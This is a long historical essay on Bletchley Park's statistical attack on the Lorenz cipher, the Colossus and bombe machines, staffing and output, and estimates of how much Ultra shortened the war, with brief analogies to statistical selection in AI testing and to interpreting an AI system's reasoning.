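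Good and colleagues say that the section found the period of 41 "almost accidentally". Tutte says that if he had missed the diagonal, he would presumably have tried the other impulses, and rows of 575 would have worked on the fifth, because 575 is 25 × 23. He supposes that people would then have praised his reasoning instead of his luck. I find this fairly convincing, and it suggests that a newcomer with a textbook method and some free time had a good chance of success. A crash programme could have many such newcomers working separately on a problem. The case gives less support to putting them all on the idea that already looks most promising.

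More staff could not have made up for a lack of German mistakes. Tutte names two serious ones, the long depth and the badly chosen psi patterns, and thinks the Germans would have got away with either one alone. The psi wheels moved at about 70 per cent of characters. For the psi stream to change as seldom as it did, neighbouring signs on the first psi wheel must have differed in only about 36 per cent of places:

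0.70 × 0.36 ≈ 0.25.

Early in 1942 the section obtained about 1,000 characters of key from a new depth, and its method failed. The Germans had changed the psi patterns so that neighbouring signs differed in about 70 per cent of places, and 0.70 × 0.70 is roughly a half. The signs of key in two neighbouring columns therefore agreed in about half the rows whatever the chi wheel did, so counting agreements revealed nothing. If the Germans had used such patterns in August 1941, adding clerks would not have made the method work. In July 1942 Turing found a hand method that could analyse such keys, but he already knew how the machine was built.

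The section solved the March wheels with the help of another German mistake. Two messages had indicators that differed only in the letter that set one chi wheel, so their keys differed in only one impulse. Skilled linguists read both messages from the other four impulses. Bletchley Park first read current Tunny traffic in July 1942, about six months after working out the machine.

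## Colossus and the statistical attack on Lorenz traffic

Between July and October 1942, Bletchley Park read nearly every Tunny message it intercepted. Major Ralph Tester had formed a section for the work, known as the Testery. The twelve-letter indicators made the messages easier to break because a given indicator letter stood for the same position of the same wheel all month, so each message the section solved helped it solve the next.

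At the end of October the Germans closed their only Tunny link and opened two others, which Bletchley named Codfish and Octopus. Operators on these links looked up their wheel settings in a book and sent only the entry number, so an outsider could not learn the settings from it. Two messages with the same number were still in depth, and operators sometimes sent as many as ten on one number. The Testery could read these messages and use them to work out the patterns of dots and crosses on the wheels. But it could not read a message that was not in depth, even when it knew every wheel pattern, because it had no way to find the wheels' starting positions.

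### Turing's hand method

Turing's method of July 1942 found the wheel patterns from a stretch of key supplied by a depth. The key was the sum of a chi stream and a psi stream, and the five psi wheels all stood still together at about 30 per cent of characters. Turing first differenced the key, adding each character to the next. In the result, a dot meant the sign had stayed the same and a cross meant it had changed. Where the psi wheels stood still, they contributed only dots, so the differenced key there came from the chi wheels alone.

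The codebreaker picked a character of the differenced key and assumed that the psi wheels had stood still there. This gave him one sign on each chi wheel, which he wrote in again each time that wheel came round, every 41 characters for the first wheel and every 23 for the fifth. Each of those places gave him a clue to the other four wheels. If the sign matched the key, the psi sign on that impulse had not changed, and the others probably had not either. Such guesses were right about 70 per cent of the time.

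The codebreaker then checked his guesses against each other. Two guesses about the same position on a wheel agreed about 58 per cent of the time if the starting assumption was right, and about half the time if it was wrong. In an example from Good and colleagues, guesses about the third chi wheel agreed 38 times and disagreed 25 times. If the agreement was poor, he rubbed everything out and started again from the next character.

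The original method needed at least 500 characters of key. To get key from a single message, a codebreaker would have needed the plain text he was trying to find.

### Tutte's count of dots

In November 1942 Tutte found a way to attack a single message when the wheel patterns were known. Write Z for the cipher text, P for the plain text, χ for the chi stream and ψ for the psi stream as the machine actually added it, pauses included. Then Z = P + χ + ψ. Write Δ for differencing. Since adding a stream to itself cancels it,

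ΔZ + Δχ = ΔP + Δψ.

A codebreaker who tries the right chi positions can therefore strip the chi wheels out of the message. He needs some way to tell that he has done so, although what remains is still in cipher. On any single impulse there was little to see, because since March 1942 the Germans had chosen the psi patterns so that Δψ had as many dots as crosses. Tutte's idea was to add the first two impulses together:

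ΔZ₁ + ΔZ₂ + Δχ₁ + Δχ₂ = ΔP₁ + ΔP₂ + Δψ₁ + Δψ₂.

The psi part of this sum is 71 per cent dots. At the 30 per cent of characters where the psi wheels stand still, both signs are dots, so their sum is a dot. At the other 70 per cent, each sign is a cross about 70 per cent of the time, so the two differ, and their sum is a cross, in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of cases. Crosses therefore make up 0.7 × 0.42, or 29 per cent. The Germans had balanced dots and crosses within each impulse, but the sum of two impulses remained unbalanced because all five psi wheels stopped together. As long as they did so at 30 per cent of characters, and the first two had patterns that changed equally often, the share of dots could not fall below 65 per cent.

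The plain text also helped. In a sample of Octopus messages, ΔP₁ + ΔP₂ was a dot 63 per cent of the time. The Research Section put this down largely to double letters, which difference to dots, because operators on that link typed long-drawn-out punctuation with repeated characters. The total is a dot when both parts are dots or both are crosses:

0.71 × 0.63 + 0.29 × 0.37 ≈ 0.55.

About 55 per cent of the signs are dots when the first two chi wheels are at the right positions, compared with about half at wrong positions. The two wheels have 41 and 31 positions, so there are 41 × 31 = 1,271 pairs of positions to try. Bletchley called this search the "1+2 break in".

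The attack works better on longer messages. In a message of 2,000 characters, the right setting should give about 1,100 dots and a wrong one about 1,000 on average. The standard deviation of a wrong setting's score is ½√2,000, or about 22, so the right setting should score about 4.5 standard deviations above that average.

| Length of message | Dots expected at the right setting | Standard deviation | Lead over chance, in standard deviations | Wrong settings expected to do as well |
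|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 | 15.8 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 0.005 |
| 4,000 | 2,200 | 31.6 | 6.3 | below 0.000001 |

With a message of 1,000 characters, a codebreaker should expect about one wrong setting to score as well as the right one. The right setting's score also varies by about one standard deviation, so even a 2,000-character message could be too short to identify it. Doubling the right setting's lead over the wrong ones takes four times as much text, and Bletchley Park could not make a German message longer by hiring more people.

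Not every message had 55 per cent dots, either. For machines of 1943 and later, Good and colleagues give very rough minimum message lengths for setting all the chi wheels. These range from 1,200 characters on days when the psi wheels stood still at about 36 per cent of places to 6,200 on days when they stood still at about 20 per cent.

Tutte tried the idea with paper stencils, and it worked. The first message the Research Section set this way had about 4,000 letters. A direct count would have meant looking at more than five million signs for the first two wheels. The section found a shorter way to arrange the work, but it still took far too long for regular use.

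### Heath Robinson and Colossus

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician in the Research Section, suggested doing the counting electronically, and in December 1942 GC&CS put him in charge of developing the machinery. His section became known as the Newmanry. It started with Newman, one other codebreaker, two engineers and sixteen members of the Women's Royal Naval Service (Wrens), who operated the machines.

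The first machine was called Heath Robinson, after the cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions. Newman's group commissioned it in January 1943, and it began work in June. It ran two loops of paper tape side by side, one with the message and one with the combined patterns of the chi wheels, and read both with photoelectric cells. On each pass, the machine counted the dots with the tapes in a new position relative to each other.

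This solved the problem of slow counting, but the tapes stretched and tore, which put them out of alignment. The machine had no printer at first, so two operators copied down figures as they flashed past. Text of fewer than 2,000 characters needed padding, and long runs of dots or crosses disrupted the mechanism. Staff also made mistakes, such as putting a tape on back to front. One missing letter in a tape could ruin a run, and an unnoticed mistake could take days to trace. In its first three months the Newmanry never set more than three messages in a week. It recovered by building checks into every stage, which took up about half of its operating time.

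Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office Research Station at Dollis Hill in London, had designed part of Heath Robinson and disliked its second tape. In February 1943 he proposed a machine that would generate the wheel patterns electronically and read only the message from tape. It would need between 1,000 and 2,000 valves, the glass tubes used before transistors. People at Bletchley Park doubted that so many could run together reliably and ordered more Robinsons.

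Flowers knew from his work before the war that most valve failures happened at switch-on, as the valves heated up, so a machine left running would lose very few. The director of the research station backed him, and about fifty people spent eleven months building Colossus. It ran at Dollis Hill on 8 December 1943, reached Bletchley Park in January and found wheel settings for its first message on 5 February 1944.

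| | Heath Robinson | Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | January 1943 | February 1943 |
| In use at Bletchley Park | June 1943 | February 1944 |
| Where the wheel patterns were | On a second tape | In electronic circuits |
| Characters read per second | Up to 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Electronics | Some valves, with slower relays | 1,600 valves, later 2,400 |
| Fault it removed | Counting by hand took too long | Two tapes had to stay in step |

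The first Colossus more than doubled the Newmanry's output. From the second onwards, each Colossus had five counters that could test five positions at once, which made it 12.5 times as fast as a Robinson. On speed alone, one of these later machines could match the twelve Robinsons that the Newmanry had ordered in the late summer of 1943.

Even so, trying all of the roughly 22 million settings of the five chi wheels was impractical. A later Colossus with five counters would have needed a month to do it for a 3,000-character message. Trying the 1,271 positions of the first two wheels took under three minutes. The operator then usually tried the 598 positions of the fourth and fifth wheels together and the 29 of the third, for a total of 1,898 across all three steps. As with the bombe, most of the saving came from splitting the problem into parts, and each part needed its own test.

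The doubters had reason to want Robinsons, which were working months before Colossus. Good and colleagues credit Heath Robinson with a decisive part in the success of Colossus, because it let the Newmanry try out methods and learn what a better machine would need. For example, operators copying figures by hand made so many mistakes that the designers added automatic recording to Colossus, which delayed the machine by some weeks.

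Flowers could settle the argument by building his machine and seeing whether it kept running and counted correctly. Once Colossus had proved itself, the Newmanry asked for four more in March 1944 and had raised the number to twelve by the end of April. On 14 March Dollis Hill promised the next machine for 1 June, and it started work at eight o'clock on the morning it was due, five days before the Normandy landings. The others arrived at about one a month, and ten were working by May 1945.

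### One message from tape to German

At Knockholt in Kent, about 600 people intercepted Tunny signals and turned them into punched tape for the Newmanry. Good and colleagues reproduce the record of one Colossus run on a message of 6,020 characters. The message came from a later version of Tunny, in which the second chi wheel prevented the psi wheels from standing still at about half the characters. The excess of dots comes largely from places where the psi wheels stand still, so the operator counted only at the 3,106 places where they could have stood still.

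She could expect a wrong setting to give 1,553 dots, with a standard deviation of 28. The best of the 1,271 settings came out 3.7 standard deviations above that, which was too low to trust. She then had Colossus count the message in sections and found that the excess stopped at about the 4,500th character. Somebody had probably lost or added a letter there when receiving the message, which put the wheels out of step with the rest of the text. Over the first 4,500 characters alone, the same setting came out 4.1 standard deviations above the expected count.

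The next run gave positions for the fourth and fifth chi wheels, with a score of 4.15, and the one after that gave a clear result for the third. As a final check, the operator removed the chi wheels' contribution and counted how often each of the 32 teleprinter characters occurred. The pattern was even better than usual for a correct setting. The rest of the message fitted the same settings after a shift of one place. She had skipped a count that would have pointed her to a better second run, with a score of 7.9, so she had worked with much weaker evidence than the message contained.

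For a run on two wheels, the Newmanry called a setting "good" at 4 standard deviations and "certain" at 4.5, provided it had no close rival. Its working tables gave these settings odds of 6 to 1 and 50 to 1 of being right. When the best setting for a message scored 4 or more, the true odds that it was right were nearer 3 to 1, but at first the staff carried on with such messages believing the odds were about 23 to 1. They had based that figure on the chance of a single setting scoring 4 or more at random, which is 1 in 30,000, and on the 1,271 settings to be tried.

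At first, the staff considered only how rarely a wrong setting would score so high. They also needed to know how often the right setting would, because many messages were too short or too garbled for the right setting to score well. They corrected the mistake when they adopted Hut 8's deciban, a unit for comparing the two probabilities.

AI developers can make the same mistake when they test hundreds of versions of a system and keep the one with the best score. The Newmanry could guard against it by collecting statistics from messages that codebreakers later decrypted, which showed what correct settings usually scored.

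If all five chi wheels were set, a machine removed their stream from the cipher text and printed the result, called the de-chi, which went to the Testery. The de-chi was the plain text with only the psi stream added. Codebreakers there looked for places where the psi wheels had stood still and so added the same character several times in a row. Full stops were the best place to start, because operators typed each one as a figure shift, M, a letter shift and a space, which Bletchley wrote as 5M89. Experienced codebreakers could recognise 5M89 on sight with any repeated letter added to it.

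In this example the codebreaker recognises 5M8 with S added three times:

```
de-chi   C Q P Q V B G Q F F Y J E B 4
psi      R Z G G S S S W 9 J J T X I I
plain    9 I N F 5 M 8 9 D I V 5 M 8 9
```

The plain text is "INF. DIV.", for infantry division. Each further word he guessed gave more of the psi stream, and a wrong guess soon led to a psi stream that no set of wheels could produce. If the psi patterns were known, about ten characters were enough to find where the psi wheels started. About 120 characters fixed the two motor wheels. A machine then deciphered the whole message, and another group read the result and sent it to the right intelligence section.

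The Research Section had argued in 1942 about whether to find the psi wheels by guessing words or by more counting, and both turned out to work. When Colossi became plentiful at the end of 1944, the Newmanry set all twelve wheels on many messages by machine. It then used a simple check. Three of the 32 characters never occur in a correctly received plain text, so a stretch of about 200 characters without any of them meant that the settings were right. Random characters would pass with probability

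(29/32)²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹.

This was a decisive check that needed no linguist, although somebody had to know what German operators typed in order to devise it.

When the usual runs all failed on a message, the staff could try every other combination that might help, which they called flogging. They did this for important messages or when they had nothing else to do, and sometimes, according to Good and colleagues, to show off to the duty officer or the Wrens.

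### How the Germans changed the machine

The Germans improved Tunny several times during this work. In February 1943 they introduced the version in which the second chi wheel affected the movement of the psi wheels. This complicated the Testery's work on depths, but it often made the statistical evidence stronger. Once the codebreakers knew the second chi wheel's position, they also knew where the psi wheels could not have stood still, and they could ignore those places, as the operator did in the example above.

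A more serious change appeared in March 1943 on the link between Rome and Tunis, which Bletchley called Herring. Pairs of messages arrived with the same number, but nobody could read them as depths. The Research Section already knew that month's wheel patterns from earlier traffic, so it applied the new statistical method by hand to one message of about 6,000 letters. In the de-chi it found a passage full of repeated letters, such as DDDD and CCCC. The codebreakers guessed that the plain text there was a single letter typed over and over, which would make the passage the psi stream with a constant added. They tested this against the psi wheels and it fitted. The plain text was a long row of Zs followed by a long row of spaces.

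They could now decipher both messages and compare them. The wheels had started in the same positions, but the psi wheels had moved differently. Whenever the movements differed, the two plain texts had differed in their fifth impulse two characters earlier. The Germans had made the psi wheels' movement depend on the message, so two messages with identical settings soon had different keys.

This device prevented depths, but if the receiving station got a single fifth impulse wrong, the rest of the message became nonsense and the sender had to repeat it. Under pressure in Tunisia, the operators stopped using it and then sent a huge amount of traffic, most of it in depth, presumably because they had no time to reset their machines. In May 1943 the Testery deciphered more than 1.4 million letters from messages it had broken by hand. It did not reach that figure again until March 1944.

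In December 1943 the device came back on nearly all links, and depths on those links disappeared. The Testery lost its main source of decrypts and, because Turing's method needed key from a depth, its usual way of finding wheel patterns. Newman's section, which some members of the Testery had at first regarded with amusement, was now essential to all work on Tunny. Newman had already been developing machines for a year. Without that work, the codebreakers would have had to start developing them when their hand methods failed.

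The codebreakers now had to recover the chi patterns from cipher text alone, using a method Tutte had already suggested. They added together the first two impulses of the differenced cipher and wrote the result into a rectangle of 41 by 31 cells. Each cell stood for one pair of positions on the first two chi wheels, and each pair recurred every 1,271 characters. If a cell collected more dots than crosses, the differenced patterns probably had the same sign at those two positions. If it had more crosses, they probably had opposite signs. From a rough guess at one wheel's pattern, the codebreakers could work out the likely pattern of the other, use that to improve the first, and continue until neither changed.

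Good and colleagues give roughly 4,000 characters as the shortest single message from which the codebreakers could recover wheel patterns, which puts only about three signs in each cell. The codebreakers found the January 1944 chi patterns for one link, Bream, within a fortnight, before Colossus was in action. The Testery then recovered the psi patterns within an hour, helped by two messages with the same number and by psi wheels that stood still unusually often. February's psi patterns took much more effort because the wheels stood still less often and the codebreakers had no such pair of messages.

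Until the summer of 1944 the chi patterns on each link lasted a month, and the psi patterns a month or longer. Then the Germans began to change every pattern daily. Good and colleagues say in one place that daily changes began in July 1944, and in another that they applied to all links from 1 August. Both statements can be true if daily changes spread from link to link during July.

An online transcription of a later chapter of their report gives the date as July 1943, but this must be a mistake, because the same report describes monthly chi patterns on Bream in January and February 1944. *The Newmanry History* (2001), from Tony Sale's Codes and Ciphers, is part of the same online edition and warns readers not to rely on the text for quotation, since it came from optical character recognition. The wrong year may be a scanning error or a slip in the original typescript.

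Once the wheel patterns changed daily, finding them opened up only one day's messages on a link instead of a month's. The Newmanry eventually assigned three Colossi and about eighteen Wrens a shift to finding wheel patterns. The two sections nevertheless produced more in August 1944 than in any earlier month, and their output kept rising.

They could do this largely because they had ordered more Colossi in the spring, before the change. Colossus was also flexible. Flowers had designed it to find wheel positions when the patterns were known, but its users discovered they could make it test a pattern one sign at a time. From September 1944 the Germans no longer used the device that depended on the plain text, having decided it wasn't worth the trouble, and the Testery began to get depths again.

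The machines therefore helped most when the codebreakers already had a method and the Germans had increased the work it required, as they did with the daily change. The December device was harder to deal with because it took away the depths that the old method needed. Extra staff in the Testery could not have brought them back, but another section had been developing a method that did not depend on depths.

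### Staff and output

The Newmanry had 28 people in September 1943, 93 in April 1944 and 225 in September 1944. By May 1945 it had 26 cryptographers, 28 engineers and 273 Wrens, with ten Colossi and three Robinsons. None of the Wrens had studied mathematics at university. New arrivals had up to a fortnight's training in the teleprinter alphabet and the workings of Tunny, and then usually kept to one job.

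In the week ending 31 March 1945 the Newmanry set the chi wheels on 358 messages. It also set the psi and motor wheels on 151 messages and found 23 new sets of wheel patterns. In its first three months it had managed at most three messages a week. Since September 1943 its staff had grown about twelvefold and its weekly output of chi settings more than a hundredfold, so by this rough measure output per person had risen about tenfold.

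The comparison makes the later period look better than it should, because the first months were full of breakdowns and the people who built the machines aren't counted. But it suggests that better machines and methods mattered about as much as extra staff. Without them, the extra staff would have been far less useful, since a hundred more people with paper stencils could not have set 358 messages in a week.

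Some accounts, without a clear source, give a total for the whole war of 13,500 decrypts from almost 168,000 intercepted transmissions, or about 8 per cent. That percentage would understate the method's success rate, because Bletchley Park never tried to read everything. At a meeting each morning, staff chose which links and messages would get tapes and machine time, and many transmissions would have been too short for the statistics to work.

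Tape production often limited work even on messages that the codebreakers wanted. At its best, Knockholt's punching room produced about 400,000 letters a day, enough for 100 messages of 4,000 letters. It could not always keep up with the Newmanry's orders, and the Colossi lost a good deal of running time because tapes arrived late or contained mistakes. In the autumn of 1944 the Newmanry gave Knockholt a simple hand counter so that staff could check the length of each tape, and the tapes immediately became more accurate.

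## How Bletchley Park grew and what growth bought

The Newmanry, a small part of Bletchley Park, had 327 people at the end of the war. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) gives a total staff of 8,955 for January 1945, including 5,599 from the armed services. *From Bletchley Park to NICE* (Lamont, 2012) gives a rounder figure of 10,000 and says that three-quarters were women. Smith's total excludes the Y Service, which ran the radio stations that intercepted the messages and employed about 10,000 more people. History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018) puts the whole of GC&CS at 130 in 1939. That figure is separate from the count of about thirty people who gathered at the mansion when war broke out.

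Sources also differ on the number of bombes. Smith counts 332 by 1945, more than 100 of them in the United States. *The History of Hut 6*, the hut's own account, counts the standard machines at the British outstations and lists about forty special ones separately. The table's figures for keys and traffic come from the same history, which records them as milestones, so their dates are approximate. German operators split long messages into parts, and Hut 6 counted each part separately.

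| Year | Staff | Bombes in Britain | Keys Hut 6 broke in one month | Message parts intercepted for Hut 6 in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | About 130 | None | None | – |
| 1940 | – | 2 by August | – | – |
| 1941 | – | 6 in late summer | 79 | – |
| 1942 | 613 Wrens and 400 members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force in December | – | 241 (by July) | 64,000 (by July) |
| 1943 | 1,874 Wrens in December | 62 standard machines running in September | 412 (April to October) | 93,000 (April to October) |
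| 1944 | 2,546 Wrens in the winter | 128 standard machines running in December | 945 (June to November) | 156,000 (June to November) |
| 1945 | 8,955 in all in January | About 200 of all types | – | – |

It is harder to say how many messages Bletchley read in a day. Copeland's figure of 39,000 Enigma messages a month in 1942 works out at about 1,300 a day. Campbell, in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, gives roughly 324,000 naval decrypts from June 1941 to January 1945, or about 240 a day. Dividing one published total by another does not give the share of messages that Bletchley read. *Mechanising the Information War* reports that stations in the United Kingdom intercepted about 40,000 messages in November 1942, close to Copeland's monthly figure, but Hut 6 alone recorded 83,000 message parts in one month at around that time.

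### A weather report from Kraków

In October 1942 Hut 6 discovered that an SS station in Kraków was sending weather reports for all of Europe on a key that Hut 6 called Orange. These reports are a good example of how many people handled a message.

An operator at an intercept station first heard the Morse through headphones and wrote down the letters. Beaumanor, one of the largest stations, had 196 radio sets and about 1,300 operators. In Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park*, one woman describes spending four-hour watches turning the knobs of her receiver up and down the German frequencies. The message then went by teleprinter or despatch rider to Bletchley, where clerks registered it and worked out which key it belonged to. Most SS stations kept the same call signs, so the Kraków reports were easy to pick out.

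Next a codebreaker had to find a crib. Each report ended with the times of sunrise and sunset in Kraków, in fixed wording. The codebreakers calculated these times from the *Nautical Almanac*, which was easy because Kraków lies almost exactly 20 degrees east, and their results nearly always matched the German ones. According to *The History of Hut 6*, this gave them a crib of about fifty letters on average.

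They usually had half the plugboard as well. Every morning between seven and eight, six or seven stations sent Berlin short reports on the number of prisoners in concentration camps. The reports used ten letters for the ten digits, in a substitution that changed daily, and were not enciphered on Enigma. Hut 6 broke the substitution in April 1942, helped by each camp's closing number being its opening number the next day. The codebreakers then noticed that whoever made up the substitution had written the digits above the first five plugboard pairs of that day's Orange key.

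With five of ten cables known, the other five can be arranged in

16! / (6! × 5! × 2⁵) = 7,567,560

ways. For the whole plugboard the number was about 150 trillion, so the reports reduced it by a factor of twenty million. A bombe could test a menu with far fewer links than usual, and could do so on spare parts of a machine that was busy with another job.

Wrens at an outstation set up the bombe, ran it and tested the stops. Operators at the Eastcote outstation logged when each job arrived, how many runs it took and when they cleared the machine. Once Hut 6 had the key, typists deciphered the rest of the day's Orange messages.

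The German text then went to Hut 3, whose staff translated army and air force decrypts, compared them with earlier ones and decided who should see them. Douglas Craig, a signals officer in Hut 3, personally sent messages to commanders in the field and to intelligence departments in London (Churchill College, Cambridge, 2022). A weather report on the Eastern Front went to the Prime Minister's desk each morning, and Hut 6 tried to break Orange before eight o'clock so that the report could include the Kraków reports.

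Mathematicians did most of their work before any of this began, when they designed the bombe and the methods that went with it. Choosing a crib required good German and long familiarity with a network's habits. The other steps up to decryption needed trained operators, most of them women. Running one bombe around the clock took ten operators, so 200 bombes needed 2,000. Some women also broke ciphers. Joan Clarke, who had read mathematics at Cambridge, joined Hut 8 as a cryptanalyst in June 1940 and became its deputy head in 1944.

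Smith shows that codebreaking and translation had different managers and working styles from communications. Codebreakers and translators worked much as they had at university. Senior managers thought communications work was so dull that they had to "institute factory methods".

### The letter to Churchill

In the autumn of 1941, routine work was holding up the codebreakers. On 21 October, Turing, Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry of Hut 6 wrote to Winston Churchill without telling their superiors. In his introduction to their *Letter to Winston Churchill* (1941), Copeland says that Whitehall officials had ignored the codebreakers' earlier requests and that Milner-Barry took the letter to Downing Street himself.

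They were not asking for much. The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* reproduces the main points:

- The punched-card section, which Hut 8 needed for naval Enigma, had stopped working nights. This delayed the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day. About twenty untrained women clerks would allow the night shift to start again.
- Hut 6 had been unable to decipher all its Middle Eastern traffic since May. It needed about twenty trained typists.
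- In July someone had promised that Wrens would take over the testing of bombe stops, and the codebreakers were still waiting.

In a note dated 22 October, with a red label reading "Action This Day", Churchill told his chief military assistant, General Ismay, to give the codebreakers everything they wanted "on extreme priority" and to report when he had done so. On 18 November Ismay relayed a report from Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, that staff were arriving very quickly but the supply was not yet complete. Menzies was responsible for GC&CS and had reason to sound encouraging. Bletchley still had only 159 Wrens the following March, but 613 by the end of that year. Denniston lost his post as head in February 1942, and Smith cites a historian of the intelligence service who links this directly to the codebreakers' letter.

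The four men wrote in their letter that Bletchley was well supplied with bombes, which is odd, because it had only about six and the sections were competing for them. They may have been protecting Edward Travis, Denniston's deputy, who had fought to get the machines built and whom they took care not to blame. Or they may have meant that more bombes would have been little use while nobody was free to test the stops.

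### How much anyone planned

Nigel de Grey, the deputy head, wrote in a March 1943 memorandum that an ordinary tribunal would send anyone who proposed Bletchley's form of organisation to an asylum for a rest cure. The staff included civilians and members of several services, each under different rules, and most of them reported to two authorities. The organisation theorist Christopher Grey opens *Decoding Organization* with this memorandum. He finds that Bletchley became much more factory-like between 1940 and 1942, through a series of transitions. Smith agrees that it did, but says the process was often ad hoc and that quarrels over bombes and staff helped drive it.

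De Grey also pointed out that Bletchley worked. Lamont, reviewing Grey's book, thinks Bletchley goes against most of what people now believe about successful organisations. The Germans used the same few machines on every network, so once Hut 6 had a method for one key, it could divide the work into routine steps and repeat them for others. An organisation with a task like that can survive a good deal of bad management, so Bletchley's success does not show that the muddle helped.

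The decision to build bombes in quantity was different because no routine existed yet. According to an internal history of Hut 8 quoted by Smith, the bombe was expensive, nobody could be sure it would work, and its supporters had to fight "long and bitter battles" for it. Travis and Birch won those battles. If they had lost, the staff who arrived in 1942 would have had very few machines to operate.

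### What more people and machines could do

Hut 6's records from the later part of the war make it possible to see what extra machines achieved.

| | September 1943 | December 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bombes running | 62 | 128 |
| Jobs completed in the month | 7,136 | 20,887 |
| Runs in the month | 68,944 | 204,114 |
| Runs per machine per day | 37 | 51 |

The number of machines doubled and the number of runs tripled. Each bombe did nearly 40 per cent more runs a day, partly because Hut 8 had almost stopped using these machines and Hut 6's jobs suited them better. The section's history also credits better communications and the logs, because people who kept seeing their delays written down changed their routines.

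Not every bombe run broke a key, however. Between 1941 and late 1944, the number of keys Hut 6 broke in a month rose from 79 to 945, about twelvefold, while the number of bombes grew roughly twentyfold. This comparison is crude, since Hut 6 broke many of the early keys by hand and had American help with the later ones. The Germans had also made Enigma harder to break by 1944, and a section that already reads the easiest and most valuable keys will use any additional machines on harder, less valuable ones.

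Greater capacity also helped Hut 6 break keys that lacked good cribs. Quince, an SS supply key, had none after November 1943, but Hut 6 still broke it almost every day by trying large numbers of standard addresses and signatures. This was dull and took a lot of bombe time, but it nearly always worked when enough was available.

Orange, by contrast, became harder to break in January 1943, when the Germans moved the camp reports to landlines and Hut 6 stopped getting five plugboard pairs a day from them. Hut 6 had been breaking Orange on 19 days a month, but over the next seven months it averaged seven days a month. The section's historians thought that running every possible variation of the weather crib might have kept the breaks going, but Orange was not important enough to justify the machine time. That autumn Hut 6 also took away the radio sets assigned to Orange, and for a while nobody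 listened to it. More bombes and radio sets would have helped with Orange.

They would probably not have helped with a third SS key, which belonged to the Security Police. Hut 6 believed that the Poles had broken it in 1937, but nobody at Bletchley broke it during the war. The codebreakers had nothing to run on a bombe because, as far as they knew, the key's operators never chose careless settings, and no one found a convincing case of a message sent both on this key and on another that Hut 6 could read.

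Extra staff and machines sped up searches and let Hut 6 cover keys it would otherwise have had to neglect. But the discoveries that made those searches possible came from a few people, and often depended on German carelessness. For example, someone noticed that ten letters in a report on prisoners were also five plugboard pairs.

### Correct decrypts and wrong conclusions

Bletchley was regularly reading German air force Enigma by the spring of 1940, but the official historian Harry Hinsley dates Ultra's contribution only from the spring of 1941 in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992). During the fighting in Norway and France, the British had plenty of decrypts but could not use them, because they had no secure way to get them to commanders and little experience of handling them. Hinsley also finds no basis for claims that Ultra helped in the Battle of Britain.

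Once that was in place, speed mattered a great deal, and more typists and bombes could provide it. When Rommel attacked in Libya at the end of May 1942, Bletchley was reading German army keys at least a week late. From the first week of June the average delay was 24 hours, and by July the British commander, Auchinleck, believed that Rommel would certainly have reached Cairo without Ultra.

Other failures happened even though the intelligence arrived in time. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete had the full German plan of attack and still lost the island, though the Germans suffered heavy losses. Earlier that year decrypts had confirmed the size of the German build-up against Greece. The British might have concluded from them that no force they could spare would stop the Germans, but they decided to disregard them.

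In December 1944 the Germans surprised the Allies by attacking through the Ardennes. Hinsley thinks the Allies might have avoided this, and the defeat at Arnhem in September, if they had considered Ultra more carefully. He says so in a single sentence without going through the evidence, and it is always easier to pick out the signals that mattered afterwards. But decrypts were clearly hard to interpret. One might show only that a division was moving west, and the staff who read it had to decide whether the division was going to attack or wait for an attack.

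Before the Normandy landings, the Allies had to estimate the number, identity and location of the German divisions in the west, 58 in all. When they landed, they learned that the estimate was good, with only two mistakes that affected the fighting. One concerned the 21st Panzer Division, which Ultra had placed in the area of Caen. No source gave its exact position, and Hinsley considers this the decisive reason the Allies failed to take the town in the first two days.

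Reading an AI system's reasoning to find out what it intends is closer to Hut 3's work of interpreting decrypted messages than to Hut 6's work of decrypting them. Researchers may be able to read every word and still not know what the system will do. Hut 3 could at least check its interpretations against what happened in battle and learn from its mistakes. With a system powerful enough to be dangerous, waiting to see what it does may allow too much harm.

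### How much Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley's best-known estimate is that Ultra shortened the war by two to four years. Grey repeats it with Hinsley's own warning that such claims are difficult and dubious. The British Academy's *Extract relating to military intelligence work* reports a more cautious personal view from Hinsley, that Ultra shortened the war by perhaps two years and certainly one.

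He explains his reasoning in his 1992 lecture, where he first rejects the idea that Ultra won the war. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives without it, as far as anyone knows. Once the United States had joined in, the Allies were going to win, so the question is when.

Hinsley argues that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942 and Malta would have fallen. That would have delayed the conquest of North Africa from May 1943 to at least the summer of 1944, and delayed the invasion of France too. The Allies could have ignored the Mediterranean and invaded France directly, but they would have needed ships, and Ultra helped to protect those. In the second half of 1941, convoys used Ultra to avoid the U-boats, which by one calculation saved about 350 ships. Ultra also helped to defeat the U-boats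 in 1943. Hinsley thinks that without Ultra the invasion might reasonably have been delayed from 1944 to 1946. If the fighting after that had taken the same eleven months, the war in Europe would have ended in 1947, two years later than it did.

One objection is that the Allies could have moved ships and men from the Pacific and invaded sooner. Hinsley replies that even an invasion in the spring of 1945 would have met a finished Atlantic Wall, new kinds of U-boat, jet aircraft and a full campaign of V-weapons against Britain. He believes the 1944 landings succeeded so narrowly that they would have failed without Ultra.

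Campbell objects that the economic and military strength of the two sides settled the outcome. Hinsley would have agreed, and Campbell still thinks that Ultra shortened the war by many months, arguably by more than a year, so they disagree less than they seem to. Hinsley also admits that the victory over the U-boats in 1943 needed long-range aircraft, better radar, direction-finding equipment and small aircraft carriers. Without Ultra, the Allies might have put more into these and had them earlier, which makes it hard to isolate Ultra's effect on the war.

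The atomic bomb is the hardest problem for the longer estimates. The United States had one ready in the summer of 1945, a year before the delayed invasion in Hinsley's scenario. He asks what the Allies would have decided to do with it, and whether the Soviet Union would meanwhile have beaten Germany or lost to it, and says that nobody can answer. But an estimate of four years depends on the answers, since it assumes the war in Europe would have lasted until 1949. An estimate of one year depends on them much less, so it is easier to defend.

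## How each side judged the safety of its own ciphers

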